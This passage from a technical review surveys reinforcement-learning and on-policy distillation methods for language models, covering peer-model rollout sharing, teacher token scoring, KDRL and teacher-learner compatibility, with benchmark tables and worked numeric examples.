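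CoDistill-GRPO also made each training step about 18% faster than GRPO on the large model alone, even though it updates two models. That figure leaves out the extra rollouts and applies to a version in which the large model trained only on the small model's rollouts and averaged 53.7%, compared with 57.9% after ordinary GRPO. A few more steps on its own rollouts raised the large model's average to 57.3% but used up part of the time saved.

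### What the stronger model gets back

The stronger model can gain from a weaker one, according to the HACPO results. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 0.601 with its 1.7B peer and 0.575 alone. The 1.7B model reached 0.496 with Llama-3.2-1B, which scored only 0.180 before training, about the same as the 0.493 it reached with the 4B model. If a much weaker peer helps as much as a stronger one, the gain can't come mainly from the peer being more capable. It may come from seeing different attempts, including different mistakes, or from having more training examples in each step.

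In *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) take the idea further by using a small model purely as a source of varied attempts. They found that a larger Qwen3 base model beats a smaller one on the first attempt at AIME problems but can lose its lead when both get many attempts. The 4-billion-parameter model overtook the 8-billion one at about 32 attempts and the 14-billion one at about 200.

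In S2L-PO, the small model stays frozen and writes every rollout at the start of training. Its share falls linearly to zero by the halfway point, and the large model finishes training with ordinary GRPO. With groups of eight, the small model would write about four rollouts per group a quarter of the way through training.

| Learner and small model | AIME 2024, GRPO | AIME 2024, S2L-PO | MATH-500, GRPO | MATH-500, S2L-PO |
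|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with 1.7B | 15.0 | 23.8 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-14B with 4B | 18.0 | 24.4 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| InternLM2.5-7B with 1.8B | 0.1 | 4.6 | 18.6 | 22.6 |

Xu and colleagues' baselines are surprisingly low. They got 57.3% with Qwen3-8B-Base after GRPO, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the same model at 64.7% on 500 MATH problems before any training and 81.4% after GRPO. The two groups trained on different problems and tested in different ways, but the small model's rollouts may be making up for a weak training run in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and could add less to a good one.

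Withdrawing the small model matters as much as using it. When the small model wrote all the rollouts throughout training, the learner improved quickly, stopped improving and then got worse. This agrees with the result in CoDistill-GRPO, where the large model also trained on a weaker model's text to the end and lost performance. Switching gradually to the learner's own rollouts worked better than switching abruptly.

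To test whether variety was the cause, Xu and colleagues filtered the small model's rollouts until they were no more varied than the large model's. The 8-billion-parameter learner then scored 14.7% on AIME 2024, the same as with plain GRPO. The evidence that small models explore more strategies is weaker. One of the three measures is the share of distinct final answers among 64 attempts, which was 0.58 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.48 for the 14-billion-parameter one, but a model that is wrong more often will also give more distinct answers.

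### Sharing among more than two models

HACPO extends to larger groups by adding more terms to the baseline. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma3-1B together, and each scored 1.6 to 1.9 points higher than a version trained alone with triple the rollouts. Llama-3.2-1B had gained nothing when Qwen was its only peer. Jang and colleagues describe F-TIS as covering groups of models from one family that share a vocabulary. It controls the mismatch by truncating importance ratios and filtering text.

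Models that begin as identical copies can train on each other's text with almost no correction. In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) trained eight copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic, logic and pattern-recognition puzzles. Each copy had its own questions and could train on groups of rollouts from the others as if it had written them.

| Groups per round: own / from other copies | Total reward over 2,000 rounds |
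|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 562 |
| 6 / 2 | 854 |
| 4 / 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 / 6 | 946 |

Training on half borrowed and half own groups gave 94% more total reward than no sharing. With six borrowed groups out of eight, the copies' rewards swung up and down during training, which Amico and colleagues attribute to good copies learning from worse ones and to a shrinking supply of fresh rollouts. Part of the gain arose because copies that shared could discard borrowed groups in which every rollout earned the same reward and pick useful ones, while copies without sharing had to use whatever they wrote. The totals also measure reward during training, not accuracy on new questions. Some of what the copies learned from each other was the answer format, since the researchers found that a separate reward for correct formatting was no longer needed.

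Models can also share judgements without sharing text. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference answers. Each model answers a question several times, and its most common answer becomes the standard for rewarding the other model. If a learner is right 40% of the time and its peer 60%, and all wrong answers agree, the majority answer from seven attempts is right 29% of the time for the learner and 71% for the peer. Exchanging answers therefore gives the learner a much better standard than its own votes would, but gives the peer a worse one. The exchange helps both models only if each is better than the other on some questions.

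That condition is easier to meet with models from different families. Two models from the same family soon agreed on most answers, right or wrong, while models from different families continued to disagree more often and scored higher for most of training. Co-RL improved on the untrained models by an average of 3.0% to 7.9% over seven benchmarks, and beat the best earlier methods that don't use reference answers by 0.8% to 2.0%. A checker's rewards are more reliable than a peer's votes, so the method is mainly of interest for questions that no program can check.

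## Having the stronger model score the learner's own attempts

Majority votes and verifiable rewards score an answer as a whole. In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores each token of the text the learner wrote. Several laboratories now use this method to train small models, to combine specialised models into one, and to restore skills that a model lost in later training.

### Why the learner writes the text

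Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions gives the learner no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so errors can compound. Suppose the learner makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps on average. If it recovers at once, a 1,000-step solution contains about one wrong step on average. If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is wrong, and the average rises to about 368.

The $\epsilon T^2$ bound describes that worst case. Language models can correct a mistake, and researchers disagree about how much the problem matters for them. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* mentions a 2019 argument that the problem may not be critical and several papers that attribute poor text to it.

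DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm, addresses compounding errors by letting the learner act, then asking the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. Song and Zheng give two conditions for this to limit the compounding. The expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes, and the learner must be able to imitate the expert in those situations. A teacher may fail the first condition when the learner's solution has gone badly wrong.

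### One training step

1. The learner answers a batch of prompts, and the training program stores the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher reads each answer and returns its own probabilities at every position. It generates nothing, so a single pass over the text is enough.
3. The program compares the two sets of probabilities.
4. The learner's weights change to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and the changed learner writes the next batch.

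Suppose the teacher gives two tokens, A and B, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at one position, while the learner gives them 0.5 each. A token's score is again the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the learner's.

| Token | Teacher | Learner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | log(0.9/0.5) = +0.588 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 |

The learner writes each token half the time, so its average score is 0.5 × 0.588 − 0.5 × 1.609 = −0.511, the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Weighting the same two scores by the teacher's probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368, the forward KL divergence. If training moves the learner's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the scores shrink to +0.251 and −1.099 and the reverse divergence falls to 0.154. When the learner matches the teacher's 0.9 and 0.1, both scores are zero.

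The simplest version replaces GRPO's advantage with each token's score. Rollouts then don't have to be compared with one another, so the learner can learn even from a group in which every answer is wrong.

### What the two losses teach

Both divergences push the learner towards A in this example. They differ much more when the learner almost never writes the token that the teacher prefers. The last two columns of the next table show how strongly each loss pushes on a token's *logit*, the raw number that the model converts into a probability.

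| Token | Teacher | Learner | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | +0.899 | +0.009 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.500 | −0.450 | −0.005 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.499 | −0.449 | −0.004 |

Forward KL pushes A up about 100 times as hard as reverse KL, which weights each token by how often the learner writes it. A token the learner rarely writes therefore has little effect, however high a probability the teacher gives it.

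Scoring only the sampled token makes this worse. The learner will almost always write B or C here, and either one scores about −2.3. Song and Zheng explain that a negative score lowers the chosen token's logit and raises the others in proportion to the learner's current probabilities. After the learner writes B, the update raises C's logit 499 times as much as A's, although C would have scored just as low as B.

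Reverse KL therefore mostly teaches a learner to choose among tokens it already tends to produce, while forward KL can teach it to produce others. In both cases, the learner wrote the text that precedes each token. Forward KL can also make a small learner spread its probability too widely. It needs the teacher's preferred tokens at each position, whereas the sampled form of reverse KL needs only the teacher's probability for the token the learner sampled.

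### From generalized knowledge distillation to Thinking Machines

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Google DeepMind, 2023) sets out the general method, *generalized knowledge distillation* (GKD), which lets the developer choose the divergence and the share of training text that the learner writes. At each step, a random draw decides whether the answers come from the learner or a fixed dataset. The learners had already been through supervised fine-tuning, because a teacher's feedback is useful only on text of reasonable quality.

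The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the learners had 77 to 800 million. On summarisation, translation and grade-school mathematics, learners trained entirely on their own text improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as those trained with the usual distillation methods. In mathematics, accuracy generally rose with the share of learner-written text once that share passed a quarter. The best divergence depended on the task, with forward KL doing well in mathematics and reverse KL doing much better for training a model to follow general instructions.

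The method became widely known through *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025. It replaced the advantage with the sampled reverse-KL score, so developers could add the method to existing reinforcement learning software with very little new code. The update for each token uses only that token's score and ignores the scores of later tokens.

In one example, a 4-billion-parameter model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

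The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with solutions written by QwQ-32B brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts with four answers each.

| Training after the first 400,000 prompts | AIME 2024 | Compute, relative to supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, extended to 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 1 |
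| Reinforcement learning (Qwen's result) | 68% | about 1 |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 1/9 to 1/30 |

Costs fall by a factor of about nine if the teacher's solutions already exist, and about thirty if the developer has to generate them. Both comparisons are indirect, because the supervised figure is extrapolated from a trend line and the reinforcement learning figure is from a similar model that Qwen trained, with its cost converted under assumptions. According to a side note, the teacher was Qwen3-8B, which did slightly better than Qwen3-32B, although the cost estimate assumes the larger model. The learner was therefore copying a finished version of its own base model, with no capacity gap.

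A cleaner test compared the two methods from the same starting point. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the same AIME score in under ten steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. But the teacher first had to be trained with reinforcement learning, so this approach reduces total compute only if a suitable teacher already exists or several learners will use it.

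Thinking Machines also used the method to restore instruction-following ability that a model had lost in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, on chat prompts only, brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the score on the documents rose to 41%.

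### What Qwen, MiMo and GLM gained

A result from Alibaba's Qwen team prompted Thinking Machines' work. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the smaller Qwen3 models first on answers written by larger ones, then by on-policy distillation with Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship as teacher. To compare methods, the team continued training the same 8-billion-parameter model in two ways, using only mathematics and code.

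| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA (science) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher on every benchmark at a tenth of the cost, though that figure presumably excludes the cost of training the teacher. This is the strongest published comparison for a developer who already has a better model.

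The Qwen team also concludes that distillation widens the range of problems the learner can solve, because pass@64 rose on both AIME sets after distillation and stayed flat after reinforcement learning. It rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on one set and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the other, a gain of one problem out of 30 on each.

*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives more reason for doubt, because most of the gain it found was in reliability. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 4.2% to 12.0%. Its pass@64 went from 35.0% to 33.6%, and its pass@1024 fell from 70.0% to 53.3%. On the 2025 and 2026 sets, pass@64 rose by about five and eight points, but pass@1024 fell by ten points on one and stayed the same on the other.

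The method can combine several specialists into one model. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi's MiMo team first trains separate teachers with rewards for their own subjects, then trains a single learner on all their scores. The report presents this as an alternative to averaging the specialists' weights or collecting a fixed dataset from them. The model in *Micius-Flash* (2026) learned from four specialists in the same way, with a teacher chosen by task type scoring each answer.

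For *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai used distillation as the last stage of training because training for one goal after another had gradually worn away earlier skills, an effect Thinking Machines had shown on a small scale. The teachers were the final checkpoints of the earlier stages, each used with prompts from its own training set. Z.ai reports that the model quickly recovered those skills. The distillation stage also did not need GRPO's large groups of answers.

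### Adding a verifiable reward

A teacher's score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so many methods combine it with a reward for correct answers. *KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. Here $R_{i,t}$ is the teacher's score on token $t$ of rollout $i$.

*Reward shaping* adds the scores to the rollout's reward before GRPO computes the advantages:

$$r_i' = r_i + \beta\sum_t R_{i,t}$$

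A *joint loss* leaves the reward alone and subtracts a separate penalty from the GRPO objective:

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} - \beta\,\operatorname{mean}_{i,t}\tfrac12 R_{i,t}^2$$

Lowering the squared form $\tfrac12 R^2$ has the same effect as the earlier score. It moves the token's log-probability in proportion to $R$, so a positive score raises it and a negative one lowers it.

Reward shaping collapsed early in training, while the joint loss beat both GRPO and distillation alone. Judging from the formulas, this may be because shaping adds all the token scores into one number, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, as in GRPO. The sum also grows with length. At a weight of 0.002, a 10,000-token answer that the teacher finds 0.1 nats less likely per token loses 2 points, twice the reward for being correct. CoDistill-GRPO also adds its scores to the reward but divides them by the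 maximum length, which may be why it stays stable.

The learner was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter one that scored 72.5. Scores are averaged over six mathematics benchmarks after 280 steps.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher solutions | 51.5 |
| GRPO | 54.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 56.1 |
| Both, constant weight | 56.8 |
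| Both, decreasing weight | 57.2 |

The decreasing weight started at 0.005 and reached its floor of 0.001 after 80 steps. Most of the improvement over GRPO came from distillation, and the reward added about a point. The reward had a larger effect on answer length. On the 2024 AIME, the learner trained by distillation alone wrote over 6,000 more tokens per answer than the one trained with both distillation and the reward. Xu and colleagues found that, with equal training time, GRPO did about as well as distillation alone, and combining the two still did best.

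The teacher's penalty can also work against the reward by lowering the probability of a correct answer written in the learner's own way. When Xu and colleagues applied the penalty only to wrong answers, accuracy stayed about the same and answers became more than 10% shorter. Applying it only when every attempt at a problem failed helped little, which suggests that the teacher's scores are also useful on problems the learner can sometimes solve.

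### Training on the teacher's preferred token

KDRL still relies on reverse KL, which gives little direction when the teacher prefers tokens that the learner rarely writes. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, replace the score with an instruction. At each position in the learner's own text, the teacher names its most probable next token $y_t^T$, and the learner trains to make that token more likely:

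$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} - w\sum_t -\log\pi_\theta(y_t^T\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

This resembles supervised fine-tuning, except that the learner wrote the text before each target. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the target is always A, so the loss starts at −log 0.5 = 0.693 and training keeps raising A's probability toward 1, past the teacher's 0.9. In a short test, a smaller learner scored 33.6% when trained on the single token and between 33.0% and 34.8% with each of four richer versions of the teacher's distribution, although the single token should carry less information.

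The weight $w$ begins at 0.002 and falls to zero by step 200 of about 300, after which the learner trains on the reward alone. Keeping the weight constant led to an early plateau. Spreading the decline over the whole run or starting ten times higher also did worse.

The main test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the learner and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general reasoning model with a very different style, as the teacher. The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks and three on science and general knowledge.

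| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| On-policy distillation with reverse KL | 25.7 | 18.4 |
| KDRL | 41.7 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 43.4 | 52.1 |
| LUFFY | 44.4 | 56.4 |
| Preferred token, constant weight | 44.1 | 56.0 |
| Preferred token, decreasing weight | 45.6 | 56.8 |

With a teacher this different from the learner, reverse KL did worse than training without a teacher, and using the preferred token did somewhat better than plain GRPO. The gain of 2.2 points in mathematics is modest compared with what other training can do for this learner. Limozin and colleagues brought the same model to 57.0 on these benchmarks with supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions followed by GRPO. In Liu and colleagues' tests, supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen3 teacher's solutions reached only 39.5. They did not try their method after a strong supervised stage,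 which is where Qwen and Thinking Machines apply on-policy distillation.

### When the teacher returns only text, or uses different tokens

If a service returns only text, a developer could in principle find the teacher's preferred token at each position in the learner's answer by sending the answer up to that point and requesting one more token. A 5,000-token answer would take 5,000 requests, so developers look for coarser signals.

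One way to score the learner's answers is to ask the teacher for a written grade of each. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes this as effective but expensive, because the teacher has to read every new attempt throughout training. Generative Adversarial Distillation, from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, instead trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell the teacher's answers from the learner's. The discriminator's score for each of the learner's answers becomes the reward for GRPO, and the discriminator keeps training as the learner improves. The teacher answers each prompt only once, in advance. *SODA* (2026) points out that both networks first need a warm-up stage, which for the learner is one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

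With this method, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in its answers to chat prompts, as graded by another model. The result is good evidence about chat quality. However, a discriminator can reward an answer for sounding like the teacher. It also gives each answer a single score, so the method loses the token-level detail that made distillation attractive.

If the teacher's probabilities are available but the teacher and learner use different tokenizers, the per-word totals used for importance ratios can also score each word. Within a word, however, the teacher has no next-token distribution that matches the learner's choices, so forward KL cannot be computed there. *SimCT* (2026) concerns recovering this lost supervision. Hugging Face's GOLD method also aims to work with any teacher and learner.

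### Engineering costs

A complete comparison needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a 1,000-token answer from a Qwen model, that is about 150 million numbers (Patiño, Rasul and colleagues, 2026, *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL*). Programs usually keep only the most probable tokens, which are the teacher's top choices for forward KL and the learner's for reverse KL. With reverse KL, the teacher's server therefore has to look up the probabilities of the learner's tokens, even those the teacher ranks low.

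Training on only the teacher's top tokens can become unstable if the remaining probability is discarded. Xu and colleagues kept the top tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, which in effect gave every other token a probability of zero. Reverse KL then penalized the learner heavily for using any of those other tokens, and training became unstable. *Micius-Flash* uses forward KL with the teacher's top 32 tokens and puts all the remaining probability into one extra category, so the other tokens are not treated as having zero probability.

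Large teachers don't fit on the GPUs that train the learner, so they run on a separate server. Model-serving software is designed to generate text, but here it must return probabilities for text the learner has already written. Patiño and colleagues cut the slowest response times about tenfold by batching requests from several training GPUs, and made the replies about five times smaller by using a binary format.

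Generating the learner's answers can also be the bottleneck. Training often processes one answer at a time to save memory, but generating answers that way leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused. Patiño and colleagues generated all 64 answers for an update in one batch, which cut generation time from 80 seconds to 1.9. Training stays on-policy because the weights do not change until all 64 answers have contributed to the update.

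Using the faster software, they trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on mathematics with two teachers, one of 30 billion parameters and one of 235 billion. The larger teacher scored almost ten points higher on the 2025 AIME. Both learners improved a great deal and finished at nearly the same level.

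## When the stronger model's scores mislead the learner

Patiño and colleagues found that their larger teacher helped the learner barely more than the smaller one did. In other experiments from 2026, a strong teacher failed to improve the learner or lowered its accuracy, while a weaker teacher improved the same learner. Such failures can occur in supervised fine-tuning because the teacher's solutions suit the learner poorly, but in on-policy distillation the teacher only scores the learner's own outputs. The problem must therefore lie in the scores or in how the learner responds to them.

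### Two conditions for a useful teacher

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared pairs of teachers and concluded that a useful teacher reasons in a way compatible with the learner's reasoning and offers something the learner has not already seen in training. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

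In a test of compatibility, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from two teachers of 4 billion parameters. One was Qwen3-4B, the finished model, with its long-reasoning mode off. The other was Qwen3-4B-Base after GRPO, which was expected to reason more like the learner because both started as base models. The GRPO teacher scored slightly lower on the benchmarks but produced the better learner.

Li and colleagues measured compatibility with an *overlap ratio*. At each position in the learner's text, they calculated the share of each model's 16 most probable next tokens that appeared in both models' lists. The GRPO teacher began with a higher ratio. The other teacher's ratio caught up during training, but its learner never became as accurate as the GRPO teacher's learner.

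The learner for the second condition was R1-Distill-1.5B, DeepSeek's small model trained on R1's responses. It gained little from R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same training process, but much more from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is R1-Distill-7B after further reinforcement learning. Qwen3-1.7B likewise gained more from Qwen3-4B after that teacher had gone through reinforcement learning. A higher-scoring teacher leaves more room for improvement, so Li and colleagues also calculated how much of the initial gap each learner closed. That share was also larger with the teachers that had extra training.

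In the reverse experiment, JustRL-1.5B, which is R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning, learned from R1-Distill-1.5B. Its accuracy fell almost exactly to the level it had before reinforcement learning. When R1-Distill-7B was the teacher, accuracy fell to the same level along a nearly identical curve, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

These experiments are good evidence that a teacher's benchmark score doesn't predict how useful its token scores will be. The second condition, that the teacher has something new to offer, is harder to establish because Li and colleagues infer it from the teacher's training history. The teachers that met this condition had all gone through reinforcement learning, which may make a model a better teacher for some other reason.

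### What changes in a successful run

Li and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B with two different teachers. With JustRL-1.5B, the learner closed more than 80% of the gap, and the overlap ratio rose from about 72% to over 91%, or from about 11.5 to over 14.5 shared tokens out of 16. With the slightly stronger R1-Distill-7B, the learner did not improve, and the overlap ratio barely changed.

The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability throughout. Training on these tokens alone worked about as well as training on all 16 of the learner's top tokens, while training only on the unshared tokens worked much worse. This is largely to be expected with reverse KL, which mostly trains a learner to choose among tokens it already tends to write.

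In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Distilled learners did better with up to about 64 attempts, but the untrained model eventually caught up. Wang and colleagues conclude that distillation helps a learner find solutions it could already reach. This conflicts with a literal reading of Li and colleagues' "new knowledge", but the two are compatible if the teacher passes on better judgement about when to use an existing skill.

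### How a capable teacher gives a bad score

1. The learner writes part of a solution, which may contain a mistake or an approach the teacher would rarely choose.
2. The teacher has to assign probabilities to the next token as though it had written this text itself. It has had little practice with such text, so its probabilities are less reliable.
3. If the text contains a mistake, the teacher's probability splits between continuing from the mistake and turning back, as *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes.
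4. The training program compares this mixture with the learner's probabilities and updates the learner, whether or not the mixture leads to a right answer.

Suppose that after a wrong step the teacher gives a probability of 0.5 to a token that continues the same reasoning and 0.4 to "wait", while the learner gives them 0.9 and 0.05. The tokens' scores are −0.59 and +2.08, so training makes the learner write "wait" more often. This helps if the learner can then find its mistake. If it can't, it learns to write "wait" without correcting anything, and its next rollouts contain more confused text for the teacher to score.

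Scores can also weaken over the course of a response. In an example from *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026), their standard deviation fell from 2.08 to 0.61 because both models' predictions increasingly depended on the same earlier text. If both models give a wrong continuation a probability of 0.95, its score is zero and the learner gets no correction.

Several studies measured the effect by having the teacher continue text that the learner had started. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation in mathematics is highly sensitive to the choice of teacher and loss. Its project page reports that Qwen3-14B correctly answers 62.1% of a set of graduate-level science questions on its own, but 46.0% when it has to continue the learner's text.

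Li and colleagues used rollouts of more than 16,000 tokens. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 37 points higher than when the learner continued. When it took over after 16,000 tokens, the difference was 2 points. The difference may have shrunk partly because the answer is already settled by then.

*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher became markedly less successful at finishing a wrong attempt as the learner's part grew longer. The paper therefore proposes training on the whole of a correct response but only on the opening of a wrong one.

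Unreliable probabilities can't explain every failure. Li and colleagues found that an unsuccessful teacher's scores distinguished correct from incorrect responses just as well as a successful teacher's did. When they averaged each response's token scores, a randomly chosen correct response had a higher average than a randomly chosen incorrect one 75% of the time with the unsuccessful teacher and 73% with the successful one.

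### Right attempts and wrong attempts

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, a study from Apple, checked the teacher's advice at individual tokens without training anything. Wherever the learner's rollouts branched, they sampled many completions of each branch and counted the correct ones. If the learner gives token $j$ a probability $\pi_j$ and succeeds with probability $s_j$ after writing it, the ideal push on that token's logit is

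$$\pi_j\,(s_j - \bar s), \qquad \bar s = \sum_k \pi_k s_k.$$

Reward-based training with Dr. GRPO would approach this update with enough rollouts. The update for distillation with reverse KL has the same form, with the teacher's score $\log(p_j/\pi_j)$ in place of $s_j$. The *gradient alignment score* is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Here is a made-up example.

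| Token | Learner | Success rate | Teacher | Ideal push | Teacher's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 80% | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 40% | 0.1 | −0.06 | −0.27 |
| C | 0.2 | 40% | 0.4 | −0.04 | +0.18 |

The alignment is 0.45. The teacher correctly pushes the learner away from B but also towards C, which is no better.

Armandpour and colleagues tested Qwen3 learners with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Their eight teachers were three larger Qwen3 models and five copies of the learner with worked solutions in their prompts (*self-distillation*). Each question took between 45,000 and 200,000 additional rollouts. The table gives average alignment.

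| Learner and benchmark | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, BoolQ | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 1.7 billion, BoolQ | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| 0.6 billion, MMLU | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 1.7 billion, MMLU | 0.012 | 0.028 |

Guidance was more useful on wrong attempts in all four cases, although the last difference could be due to chance. The same pattern appeared on four AIME problems with much longer solutions. A learner that already succeeds has little to correct, so more of the differences between it and the teacher are about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

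The averages are all close to zero, while alignment at individual tokens has a standard deviation of 0.83 to 0.91. This is partly because alignment can only be 1 or −1 when just two continuations are compared. In that case, an average of 0.03 means the teacher pushes the right way 51.5% of the time. Giving more weight to choices that strongly affect success raised the average on wrong attempts to about 0.1.

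The study did not use any training run to test whether better alignment produces a better learner. KDRL gives indirect support for this idea, since accuracy stayed about the same when Xu and colleagues applied the teacher's penalty only to wrong answers.

The best teacher depended on the learner. On BoolQ, the smaller learner's alignment was 0.047 with a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution and 0.016 with Qwen3-14B. The larger learner's alignment was 0.053 with Qwen3-8B and 0.050 with its best copy, a difference well within the margin of error. The smaller learner's result agrees with Li and colleagues' first condition, since a copy reasons like the original.

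Compatibility isn't enough for competition mathematics, however. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* reports that self-distillation fails there when each problem comes with its own solution, but works for a general rule such as a fixed system prompt. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), the forward KL divergence between Qwen3-1.7B and a copy that could see verified solutions fell steadily from 0.064 to 0.045, but the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 14.8% to about 9.4%.

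Strong disagreement between the two models on a token is a poor guide, although a test that looked only for it would take less computation. Armandpour and colleagues found that disagreement had correlations with alignment below 0.05. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) found a correlation of 0.126 between the size of a disagreement and how much the next 50 tokens changed. *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore sorts responses to 5,000 mathematics prompts by both disagreement and final correctness, and treats neither as proof that a particular token was wrong.

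The studies conflict over where in a response the guidance is best. Armandpour and colleagues found that alignment rose slightly with depth, because early tokens follow a template. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's advantage fell with depth. Both could be right, since responses were around 200 tokens long on BoolQ and over 16,000 in Li and colleagues' test. On a wrong attempt, guidance may be most useful after the reasoning begins but before mistakes accumulate.

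### Why a stronger teacher may add nothing

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four teachers, the finished Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without GRPO. They measured a teacher's *informativeness* as its average token score on the learner's correct responses minus its average on the wrong ones. The strongest teacher, the 4-billion-parameter model after GRPO, had negative informativeness and did worst. The smaller GRPO teacher's informativeness was negative at first but recovered, and that teacher did best.

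This disagrees with Li and colleagues, whose unsuccessful teacher gave correct responses higher scores. It also seems to contradict their finding that a 4-billion-parameter GRPO teacher helped the same learner most. The likely reason is that they applied GRPO to a base model, like the learner, while Wang and colleagues applied it to a finished model.

The size of the failure Wang and colleagues report is uncertain. They describe the learner as stuck near 2% on AIME 2025 with the strongest teacher, but their results table gives 13.5% for what appears to be the same set-up. Across seven benchmarks, the learner averaged 26.7% after plain distillation from that teacher, 28.1% after plain distillation from the smaller GRPO teacher, and 22.4% after GRPO without a teacher. On this average, the strongest teacher was slightly worse than the smaller one but better than no teacher.

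When the learner was the finished Qwen3-1.7B, training with the stronger teacher gave scores about one point higher on average over four competition sets. The learner reached 34.4%, compared with 33.4% after GRPO alone, while the teacher scored 54.0%. Closing the mismatch therefore made the stronger teacher the better choice, but the learner gained little of the teacher's advantage.

Li and colleagues suggested that an unsuccessful teacher's corrections might cancel each other out, but did not test this. In November, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*. Each position in a response contributes a change to the learner's weights. They divided the squared size of the average change by the average squared size of the individual changes. This ratio, which they call *coherence*, is 1 if every position contributes the same change and near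 0 if the changes cancel.

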